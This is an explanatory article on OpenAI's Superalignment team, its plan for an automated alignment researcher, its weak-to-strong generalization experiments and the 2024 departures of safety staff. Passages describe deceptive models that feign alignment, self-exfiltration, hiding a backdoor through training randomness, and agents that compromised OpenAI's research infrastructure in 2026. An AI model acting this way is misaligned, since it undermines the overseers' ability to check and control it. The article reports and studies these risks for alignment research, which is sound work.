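# OpenAI's Superalignment team and the departure of its alignment researchers in 2024

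## OpenAI, the alignment problem and the people who formed the team

Superalignment was a research team at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. From July 2023 to May 2024, its members worked on the problem of how people can keep control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve it and promised a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at that point. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the work into its other research. Many more of the company's safety researchers left before the end of the year, including several who had never belonged to Superalignment.

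### Alignment and the limits of human ratings

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. For a language model, this takes a separate round of training. A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well which words come next. The model can then write fluently but still be of little use to anyone with a question. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from the Superalignment team, gives the example of the base version of GPT-4, which generates good text but does not readily follow instructions.

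OpenAI's main method for turning such a model into an assistant was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which means training a model to produce the outputs that human raters prefer. Raters judge which answers in a sample of the model's output are better. Since people cannot rate every answer over a long training run, the developer uses their judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs the raters would prefer. These predictions then serve as scores for the language model's new answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

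The method became a core part of ChatGPT, with uneven results. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, gave examples in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, learned to follow instructions almost entirely from English examples but could also follow them in other languages, although it sometimes replied in English when asked in German for a summary. ChatGPT's training to refuse help with crimes carried over much less reliably, and users found that role-play prompts could get round it. Leike did not know why the first kind of training had carried over so much better than the second, and he doubted that anyone did.

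RLHF also depends on raters who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues imagine a case where they can't, in which a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A rater would need to know whether the code does what the user asked, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, and whether it is safe to run. Nobody could establish any of this by reading the code. The rater can still give a rating, but it will reflect how the code looks and how convincing the explanation sounds. The reward model learns to predict that impression, and further training pushes the language model towards code that makes a good impression. A flaw that no rater notices doesn't lower the score. Leike made the same point about factual answers, saying that RLHF "reinforces what the human thinks is true", which is a good substitute for the truth only as long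 as the human is usually right.

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Leike pictured a system that might also think far faster than a person and run as many copies working together, so that even a rater who understood each output could review only a small fraction of them. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of 5 July, Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They focused on superintelligence rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because they were unsure how fast the technology would advance and preferred to aim for the harder case.

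Leike and Sutskever also wrote that existing alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". In July 2023 they were inferring this from how RLHF works, as no general superhuman model existed to test it on. Leike described it to Filan as a widely shared belief. The argument is still strong, since its only premise is that people will fail to understand some of what such a system does. Leike and Sutskever added in a footnote that other assumptions might fail too, including that a model keeps behaving well in situations its training did not cover, and that it cannot detect and undermine its supervision during training. If the second of these failed, good ratings would be weak evidence even on tasks the raters understood perfectly.

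Leike defined the team's problem as the technical question of how to align one AI system with one set of human values, which is narrower than "making AI safe". He regarded whose values those should be, and how a society might choose them, as a separate but important question. He said the same of misuse, and of a future in which AI systems faithfully serve corporations whose aims are bad for everyone else.

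### OpenAI in 2023

A nonprofit board, bound to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, oversaw OpenAI's commercial company, which was an unusual structure for a business with a hit product. Natasha McCauley joined the board in November 2018. At the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, she testified that she had seen this structure as a defence against pressure from investors, provided that management kept the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported. The board had the power to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023. Altman soon returned, and McCauley resigned.

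OpenAI's commercial business was growing fast. The company had launched its first commercial product, paid access to its models for software developers, only in 2020. It released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher who testified on the same day as McCauley, said the company became less focused on research and more focused on products during her years there.

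This growth created competition for chips inside the company. Serving ChatGPT's users, training the next model and running alignment experiments on large models all draw on the same supply of specialised processors. Leike acknowledged the conflict when Filan asked him why OpenAI had not offered his team more computing power, saying that a company that wants to keep developing frontier models needs a great deal of it for that work. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial products needed the computing power OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission."

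### Who worked on alignment before

OpenAI had employed alignment researchers for years by then. Paul Christiano led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls the company and that appointed him to its board in September 2026. He led the research on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, according to a profile by METR, an AI evaluation group he once advised. That paper was a foundation for RLHF. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

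OpenAI suffered a larger loss in December 2020, when it announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, and "a handful" of colleagues were leaving to start a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research" (OpenAI, 2020). Amodei had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and describes himself as a co-inventor of RLHF. The project became Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Those who left included Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3.

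The usual explanation is that the group left because it thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, found plenty of evidence for this. She also found personal slights and power struggles, above all between Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. Disagreement over safety can be hard to separate from ordinary office conflict, and the people involved may not have separated them either. Whatever the reasons, OpenAI had lost one generation of safety researchers to a competitor before it set up Superalignment.

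### The two leaders and their team

Leike had spent four years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, working on RLHF and on recursive reward modelling, a scheme in which AI assistants help people judge the outputs of other AI systems. He joined OpenAI in early 2021, within a few months of Amodei's departure, and by 2023 he was its head of alignment.

Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and he and Amodei had set the direction of its research together until the end of 2020. The July 2023 announcement described superintelligence alignment as his new "core research focus". Leike talked about the problem in terms of measurements and experiments, while Sutskever, as Leike told Filan, wanted to know how to "summon" the right concepts that a model has already absorbed from human writing, and whether a model could be said to love humanity. Filan had heard from the computer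 scientist Scott Aaronson that Sutskever kept asking Aaronson to define love and goodness in the language of complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to compute.

Sutskever's role as co-leader gave the team representation in the company's leadership, since he was also chief scientist, but it tied the team to someone who would soon fall out with the chief executive. In 2023 he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, which he confirmed in court in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever played a central part in Altman's dismissal, then changed sides and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

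Most of the other members came from OpenAI's earlier alignment team, which had two halves. Practical alignment worked on the company's most capable current models, particularly GPT-4, while scalable alignment worked on problems that did not exist yet. ChatGPT's success led the two halves to separate. Leike estimated that more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred, came to work on improving RLHF for a mass product, spread across many teams. The scalable half became Superalignment. Leike wrote on Twitter that most of the old alignment team had joined it, as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* reported. Researchers and engineers from other parts of OpenAI also joined. Leike and Sutskever advertised for machine learning specialists who had never worked on alignment as well, because they saw it as fundamentally a machine learning problem.

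Leike put the team at about 20 people in the summer of 2023. He expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought it unlikely that the number would pass 100 within the four years. He was relying on AI systems to do most of the research eventually. One sub-team, led by Collin Burns, studied generalization, or how a model's behaviour in training carries over to new cases. It published a paper in December 2023, with Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Leo Gao, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jeff Wu among the primary authors. Fortune (2024) listed Burns, Kirchner and Wu among the safety researchers who had left by August 2024.

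### OpenAI's other safety groups

Outsiders often mistook Superalignment for OpenAI's safety department. The confusion began in the team's first week, when AIwire wrote that its work would revolve around the safety of current models like ChatGPT, although OpenAI had said other people were already doing that work. By the end of 2023, at least three other groups at OpenAI could also be called safety teams.

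| Group | Main concern | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Harm from models already in use | Protecting users' privacy, reducing false answers, preventing abuse |
| Superalignment | Future systems too capable for people to supervise | Research on how to train and check such systems |
| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | Testing for dangerous abilities and forecasting them |
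| Policy Research, later AGI Readiness | Whether OpenAI and the world were ready for more capable AI | Outside testing of models, papers on regulation and governance |

In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry (2023), the head of Preparedness, placed OpenAI's technical groups on a spectrum. At one end, Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's products. At the other, Superalignment worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness was in the middle, and he described its concern as bad people doing bad things with AI. His descriptions of Safety Systems and Preparedness are nearly the same, but the teams differed more clearly in the time and scale of the risks they handled. Safety Systems dealt with a product's everyday failures, including false statements that involve no bad actor, as *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* noted. Preparedness tried to work out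 how much damage the next model might make possible.

OpenAI announced Preparedness in late October 2023, shortly before the UK government's AI Safety Summit. In its paper for the summit OpenAI presented the misuse of frontier models as a challenge beyond that of aligning superintelligence, with a team of its own. The rules followed on 18 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the death or severe harm of many people. Under the framework, the company would grade each model from low to critical in four categories:

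- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion
- model autonomy

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

The autonomy category overlapped with Superalignment's concerns. A model was rated critical in that category if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's control despite the security in place at the time. Leike named this ability, self-exfiltration, as one of the two dangers that worried him most. Preparedness was to measure whether a model could do this, while Superalignment sought training methods that would keep a model from doing it even if it could, and checks that would show whether the training had worked.

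The governance work had a longer history. Miles Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018, became head of Policy Research and later became senior adviser for AGI readiness, with a team of that name. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits his teams with starting the company's programme of external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, and with driving the first of the system cards that OpenAI publishes about a model's risks. They also wrote about the regulation of frontier AI and the governance of computing power. They asked what companies and governments should do about advanced AI, whether or not anyone had solved the technical problem of aligning it.

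NBC DFW, reporting on the break-up of AGI Readiness in October 2024, dated the end of Superalignment to May, five months earlier. Later accounts sometimes conflate the two events. Piedmont Exedra, summarising Campbell's testimony, placed both at the end of 2024. Brundage and Campbell both worked on the policy side, so their departures were part of the wider loss of safety staff, not the collapse of Leike and Sutskever's team.

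### Timeline, July 2023 to the end of 2024

- **5 July 2023:** OpenAI announces the Superalignment team.
- **Late October 2023:** OpenAI announces the Preparedness team.
- **November 2023:** The board dismisses Altman, who then returns as chief executive.
- **December 2023:** The Superalignment team publishes *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.
- **May 2024:** Sutskever and Leike resign. On 17 May Fortune (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI has dissolved their team.
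- **August 2024:** John Schulman, a cofounder, leaves OpenAI, as Fortune (2024) reports.
- **23 October 2024:** Brundage announces his departure, in the dating of Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, and OpenAI breaks up the AGI Readiness team.
- **End of 2024:** Campbell leaves OpenAI.

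## The plan to build an automated alignment researcher

Leike and Sutskever planned to have AI work out how to align a superintelligence. They wanted to build a system about as good at alignment research as a person, run a great many copies of it, and have the copies align systems more capable than themselves. In the July 2023 announcement, OpenAI called this system an automated alignment researcher. About a year earlier, in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the company had already set itself the goal of building an AI aligned well enough to help people solve the rest of the alignment problem.

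Leike told Filan that the copies would first align a slightly better version of themselves, not a superintelligence, and that version would then align its own successor. The human team therefore only had to make one roughly human-level system trustworthy enough to begin. A later generation might do research very different from today's, such as designing a learning algorithm with mathematical guarantees. Leike said he didn't know what the final solution would look like, and he didn't think anyone else did.

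### What Leike meant by human-level

AI systems are usually better than people at some tasks and worse at others. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person but did arithmetic worse than someone with pen and paper. Leike therefore thought in terms of automating tasks rather than replacing employees. The team would hand over one type of task after another to AI, and its researchers would spend more of their time on the rest.

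He wanted AI to eventually take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the work left to people limits how much the team can produce. If people still do a fraction *r* of the work and the automated part takes almost no time, the team's output can grow by a factor of at most 1/*r*. Automating 90% of the work makes the team up to 10 times as productive, 99% up to 100 times, and 99.9% up to 1,000 times. A single kind of task that can't be automated can therefore limit the whole team's output, even if it used to take only a few hours of a researcher's week.

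Much of alignment research is ordinary machine learning engineering, which means coding experiments, running them and looking at the results. Leike expected the rest of the industry to automate this work for its own purposes. His team would concentrate on judgements specific to alignment, such as which experiment would most improve human oversight, or what to do after finishing a paper. Experts disagreed so much about these questions that he thought faster progress on them would have an unusually large effect.

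Leike had said that the system would not need long-term goals, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks and piece the results together. Filan saw a tension between this and the need to choose experiments well, which seems to require keeping the whole four-year project in mind. Leike answered that the prompt could describe the larger aim, while a human rater judged each suggestion by asking whether it looked better than their own ideas, without waiting for the project to end. He accepted that this might leave the system less capable than one trained on final results. A company selling a chatbot could lose customers over this, but OpenAI's only alternative to the automated researcher was to hire more people.

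### Training on work that people can't check

The plan started from a pretrained model already capable of doing research, which Leike was confident others would build. His team had to train it to do alignment research the way its supervisors intended. The training required ratings of work that humans could not reliably judge by themselves.

One source of such ratings was scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone. In the simplest version, one model writes a program and another writes a critique of it. People are bad at finding bugs, but they can often tell whether a critique is right when it points to a particular bug. In recursive reward modelling, a person and an AI assistant supervise the training of a new model on a harder task, and that model can then help the person supervise an even harder task. In debate, two AI systems argue against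 each other before a human judge. Leike thought other laboratories tended to favour particular techniques, while his team meant to try them all and compare them.

Filan worried that this could bring back the weakness of RLHF. Assistants could learn to write convincing but wrong critiques, and each round could make the mistake harder to see. Leike called this a valid concern and proposed measuring it. Researchers can plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a good answer, show a rater one version at random, and see whether AI assistance makes the rater more likely to catch the flaw.

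They can also compare the flaws a model can detect with the flaws it reports. They train one copy of the model to tell flawed answers from sound ones and ask another copy for a written critique. The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between how often the trained copy detects the flaw and how often the critique mentions it. A large gap would mean that the model can detect flaws its critiques leave out, which Leike would have taken as a sign that oversight was failing. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) called OpenAI's measured gap surprisingly small, but he was worried that it did not shrink in larger models. The test doesn't fully resolve Filan's worry either, because someone still has to decide which answers are flawed, and Leike conceded that he probably shouldn't call those labels ground truth.

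Even with good assistance, people can check only a sample of what so many copies produce. The announcement therefore paired oversight with research on generalization. Leike originally wanted to draw the sample at random from everything the system did, so that the unchecked work would be of the same kind as the checked work. In a 2022 essay, he warned that developers who relied mainly on generalization would be "flying blind". By 2023 he had become interested in whether researchers could understand generalization well enough to train a model on easy tasks, where they trusted their own judgement, and have it behave as intended on hard ones. Burns's sub-team studied this question in its weak-to-strong experiments. This kind of training would fail if the model learned only to produce what looks right to a person.

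### Telling an honest model from a good liar

Training could produce either of two models that behave alike in every ordinary test. One does honest alignment research, while the other does the same work but is waiting for a chance to act against its developers, perhaps by recommending a technique that would give it more power once adopted. In the validation stage, the team had to establish which of the two it had trained.

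OpenAI proposed to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network, such as a hidden plan. Leike wanted to keep the validation tests out of training, because training a model until it passed would select for any model that could pass, including one that was good at deception. He also wanted to check different methods against one another. The team could train one model through scalable oversight and another through generalization from easy tasks, then look for important differences between their answers.

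If developers find that a model is deceptive, they can't use it, but failing to detect the deception is much worse. To learn how likely that failure was, the team planned a final stage in which it would deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its methods detected them.

Leike wanted to run this test without building anything dangerous. He compared it to hiring someone to get past your building's security and then just shake your hand. The researchers would give the model a harmless secret aim, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and see how many hints and how much help it needed before it could lie consistently under questioning. If it needed a lot of help, ordinary models were probably still some way from that kind of deception. If it needed little and passed every check, the methods had failed. Catching the model would be less conclusive, since a model that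 researchers have taught to lie may be easier to catch than one that learned to lie during normal training.

### Why checking should be easier than doing

The plan depends on people, with some help, finding it easier to recognise good alignment research than to produce it. Leike's 2022 essay argued that this holds in many other fields. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, and most computer scientists believe there are many problems whose solutions are easy to verify but hard to find.

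Leike's best numbers came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. But if a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would already agree on about 62% of them. He also reported 94% agreement on accepting the highest-rated papers, which is much harder to explain by chance.

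He also gave exceptions. It's easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a given block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He acknowledged that his examples didn't prove the point for alignment research. But he added that if people can't recognise a good solution to alignment, a human who found one couldn't convince anyone else to use it. That would be a problem for every approach, but it doesn't make his claim more likely to be true.

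Leike was also optimistic because the first system could be quite limited. It would need no internet connection, no lasting memory and little knowledge of biology or human society. It wouldn't have to point out every flaw it detected in a proposal, as long as people could find them another way. He called it a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful.

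### How to judge the four-year deadline

The team's mid-2027 deadline was for a method of aligning superintelligence itself, which the automated researcher would help develop. Leike told Filan that by mid-2025 the team should know which techniques it would use to align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. By mid-2026, he said, the researcher should be more or less finished, leaving a year for it to help with the rest.

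To succeed by OpenAI's definition, the team had to provide evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. Leike also wanted independent auditors, because developers easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. He was most afraid of an unclear result. In his example, a company has a model that is probably aligned and could earn a billion dollars a week by releasing it, but the experts who are still worried can only report that their latest tests were inconclusive.

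Leike wouldn't have considered the plan a failure if the models of 2027 were too weak for research, because superintelligence would then be further off too. His team had already tried GPT-4 and found it not very useful. He said that if the models were good enough but the alignment methods were not, the team would have to tell the public, then look for more time or a different approach. Neither he nor the announcement named a result that would make OpenAI stop building more capable models.

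Leike estimated an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. The probability on a play-money prediction market was 15%, but that was for the harder goal of succeeding within four years.

### Objections to the plan

Researchers in and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argued that a system able to do good alignment research would already be too dangerous to run. They thought such research takes creative planning towards goals, and that a system that can do this can also plan against its developers. Filan asked whether OpenAI would have any problems left for a system that clever to solve if it managed to align one.

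Leike thought only experiments could show in which order these abilities appear. Developers could measure how well a model lies or copies itself out of their control, and compare that with how much it helps with research. He also thought much weaker systems could help, and gave the example of an engine that proves mathematical theorems, because a simple program can check every proof.

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were doing a good deal of useful research. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company temporarily shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. Leike was right that AI could become useful for research before it became catastrophic,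 but the useful systems could also compromise the computers they worked on.

Another objection is that people may accept subtly wrong research. Leike admitted in 2022 that checking gets harder when the author is trying to deceive. A malicious system could hide a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. Reviewers couldn't safely test suspect code by running it, so rewriting it might be easier. Researchers studying how to make models disclose everything they know had raised a harder case, in which a model designs a drug but can't explain why it is safe. Leike's answer was to discard work that the system can't justify and accept the loss. That is reasonable for a program with an unexplained step, but it helps less with a judgement about which research direction is promising.

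Leike later ran into this difficulty at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", where people struggle to judge the answers, despite spending much of 2025 on them. He didn't think this ruled out automated alignment research, because many parts of the field now have numerical measures that an AI system can work to improve. A commenter replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. The commenter added that even writing code involves fuzzy judgements, so nobody can set them aside for special checking. The essay suggests that models repeat their most interesting results, but I don't think this answers the objection, since a model can repeat its own mistake.

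The plan might also speed up AI in general, as Leike acknowledged, because most day-to-day alignment work is normal machine learning research. He argued that other researchers would automate their work anyway, and that alignment, as the smaller field, would gain more from the same tools. He added that developers could move processors to alignment research whenever it fell behind, which assumes that the people who control the processors will want to move them. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, the number of processors assigned to Astra fell by 59% in a week, within the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, according to OpenAI.

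Mowshowitz (2026) made the same objection to OpenAI's current strategy in *An Alien Mind*. He quoted Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who wrote that OpenAI was not prioritizing mathematics research because of the urgency it felt about automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then do the same. Mowshowitz pointed out that the two goals require very similar technology. Leike had not disputed this in 2023. He thought very fast progress was reasonably likely and that only automated researchers could do alignment work quickly enough to keep up.

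If nobody knows how to align these systems, it may be safer to stop building them for a while than to ask them for help. Pachocki now accepts part of this argument. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he wants OpenAI to speed up alignment work and slow the scaling of capabilities, but says one company can't do this alone. In 2026, leaders of AI laboratories signed a statement, reprinted by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, that society may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the tools to slow the whole field. Leike wrote in 2022 that it is easier to ask for more resources than to ask other people to stop work they are excited about. These difficulties are not evidence that a pause would be less safe. Filan did suggest that holding back an AI system could harm safety by also holding back any alignment research it could do, but this is a loss only if the system is trustworthy.

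### Where the idea stood in 2026

OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher after it dissolved the team, but widened it to AI research as a whole. In autumn 2025 Pachocki said the company expected AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced researcher by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It used "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system planned for 2028 would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

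The company reported that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gave newer figures from November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Most of this is the engineering work that Leike had expected the industry to automate without his team's help.

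OpenAI claimed much less for alignment research. It wrote that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher" and that automated research could help solve alignment. Its September figures cover the whole research organisation and don't separate alignment from other work. The company also wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and could not assume that alignment would keep pace with capabilities. Leike was more hopeful in January 2026, when he wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight", based on his experience with Anthropic's models. On his 2023 schedule, it would have been nearly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher of any kind is now about eight months after Superalignment's deadline for solving the whole alignment problem.

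## The weak-to-strong experiments

Nobody could try RLHF on a superhuman model in 2023, so Burns's sub-team tested a scaled-down version of the problem. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system, then trained the large model on the small one's answers. Burns and colleagues released the results on 14 December 2023 as the Superalignment team's first paper, along with code for running similar experiments.

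Two outcomes seemed plausible beforehand, and Burns told an audience a few days before the release that his own intuitions conflicted. The large model might simply learn to reproduce the small model's answers, including the mistakes, since it is trained to match them. But it also came out of pretraining with abilities the small model lacked. For example, a model that can write complicated code has presumably learned something about whether code does what a user asked for. The small model's labels then only have to make clear which task the large model should perform, and they can do that even if many of them are wrong. Burns and colleagues hoped the large model would do better than the small one that labelled its training data, and they called this result weak-to-strong generalization.

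### Three training runs and a score

Each experiment needs a task for which the researchers already have the correct answers. They finetune three models on it, which means training a pretrained model further on examples of that one task.

1. They train a small model on correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor, and it then labels a second set of examples that it has not seen.
2. They train a large model on the supervisor's labels alone. This model is the strong student.
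3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

The team combined the three test results into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

"Weak-to-strong" here is the strong student's performance. Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained only on correct answers has a PGR of 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

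PGR measures a share of a gap, so it can rank models differently from plain accuracy. In a side experiment with images, AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with 56.6% accuracy, labelled photographs for two students. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. The second reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only about 42%. The more accurate student got the lower score because it fell further short of its own ceiling. PGR is also more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap is small. If the supervisor and ceiling are two points apart, a half-point change in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 25 points.

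Another reason the researchers ran the image test was that their language models had probably read text much like the test questions during pretraining, which may have made the right answers easier to elicit. The image students were built on networks that had learned from pictures without labels, and they still outperformed their supervisor.

Both the ceiling and the final test require correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman system's work. An audience member asked Burns how anyone would then know that the student had generalized as intended. He suggested checking how tightly the labels constrain the result. If several quite different ways of generalizing fit the same labels, developers should not rely on whichever one they happened to get. He said this was mostly future work. Researchers still use PGR as a measure, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes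 AI agents working to raise it.

### Models and tasks

The team used base models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but were not trained as assistants. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The family does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from the GPT-4 family with roughly GPT-2's ability.

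| Setting | What the model has to predict | Form of the weak labels | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Whether an answer or statement is right | A probability | 2 |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | One move | 5 |
| ChatGPT preference data | Which of two replies a human rater preferred | A probability | 1 |

The language datasets were well-known benchmarks on subjects such as science, ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned each one into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question, for instance, became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. The researchers balanced the yes and no answers so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.

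The chess puzzles came from the website Lichess. The model received the moves that led to a position and had to generate the best next move as text rather than choose between two options. The researchers trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, used it to label another 50,000 for the student, and tested both models on 5,000 more.

The third setting was part of OpenAI's training process. A reward model scores two replies, and the difference between the scores determines how likely it predicts a human is to prefer one over the other. In the experiment, a small reward model supplied these preferences in place of human raters. The team measured only how often the student's reward model agreed with the real human choices. It left the next step of RLHF, training a chatbot against that reward model, for later work.

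The team repeatedly checked its methods against correct answers while developing them, which could have led it to pick methods that happened to suit its test data. To guard against this, it held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks during development, which makes the results more believable. Outsiders can check only some of the work, because the preference data was proprietary and the charts identify the language datasets by number for confidentiality.

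### Results of plain training

The students outperformed their supervisors in all three settings and for nearly every pairing of model sizes, even before the researchers took any steps to stop them from copying their supervisors' mistakes.

The language tasks gave the best results. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their supervisors were very weak and had been pretrained with many orders of magnitude less computing power. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The increase with student size is more encouraging for alignment, because it means larger models made better use of the same poor labels.

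In the chess experiments, performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, it fell as the student grew, and with the smallest supervisors it was close to zero. The Superalignment team's problem involved a very large gap between supervisor and student, so this trend matters more than the good results at small gaps.

Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player, so the base models could already predict good moves. PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so a student can have a positive score even when the weak labels have made it worse than it was before finetuning.

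Reward modelling gave the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were fairly close in size to their supervisors. All accuracies in this setting were between roughly 60% and 72%, so a tenth of the gap was at most about one percentage point.

That was a bad sign for RLHF, since this was the only one of the three tasks that OpenAI used to align its products. In the December 2023 version of the paper, Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. In the version they published in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference, they changed "will likely" to "may". The weaker wording suits the evidence better. The experiments show that one large model learned little from a small model's preferences beyond what the small model could already do. How well it would learn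 from human preferences depends on whether people make the same kinds of mistakes as small models.

### The confidence loss

In ordinary training, each step adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a formula that measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. If the label is wrong, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy was to add a second term to the loss that pushes the student towards its own current answer.

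Write *s* for the student's probability that the answer is yes, and *w* for the supervisor's. Let *h* be the student's prediction rounded to a definite answer, which is 1 if *s* is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

L = (1 − α) · CE(*s*, *w*) + α · CE(*s*, *h*)

CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The formula is equivalent to ordinary training on a single blended label, (1 − α) · *w* + α · *h*.

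Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, while the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 30%, and so towards changing its answer. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident in it.

The team raised α steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The gradual start matters because once α reaches 0.5, the blended label always falls on the same side of one-half as the student's rounded answer, or exactly on one-half. The supervisor can then make the student less confident in an answer but can't directly push it to the opposite one. The weak labels therefore have to have most of their effect early, when they teach the student what the task is. After that, training mostly reinforces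 the student's own interpretation of the task.

A model that trains on its own answers could drift into answering yes to everything. To prevent this, the researchers set the threshold *t* for each batch so that exactly half the examples counted as yes. This made little difference in most cases but helped a lot in a few. The method relies on knowing that half the correct answers are yes, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it could not be applied directly to a task such as writing a program.

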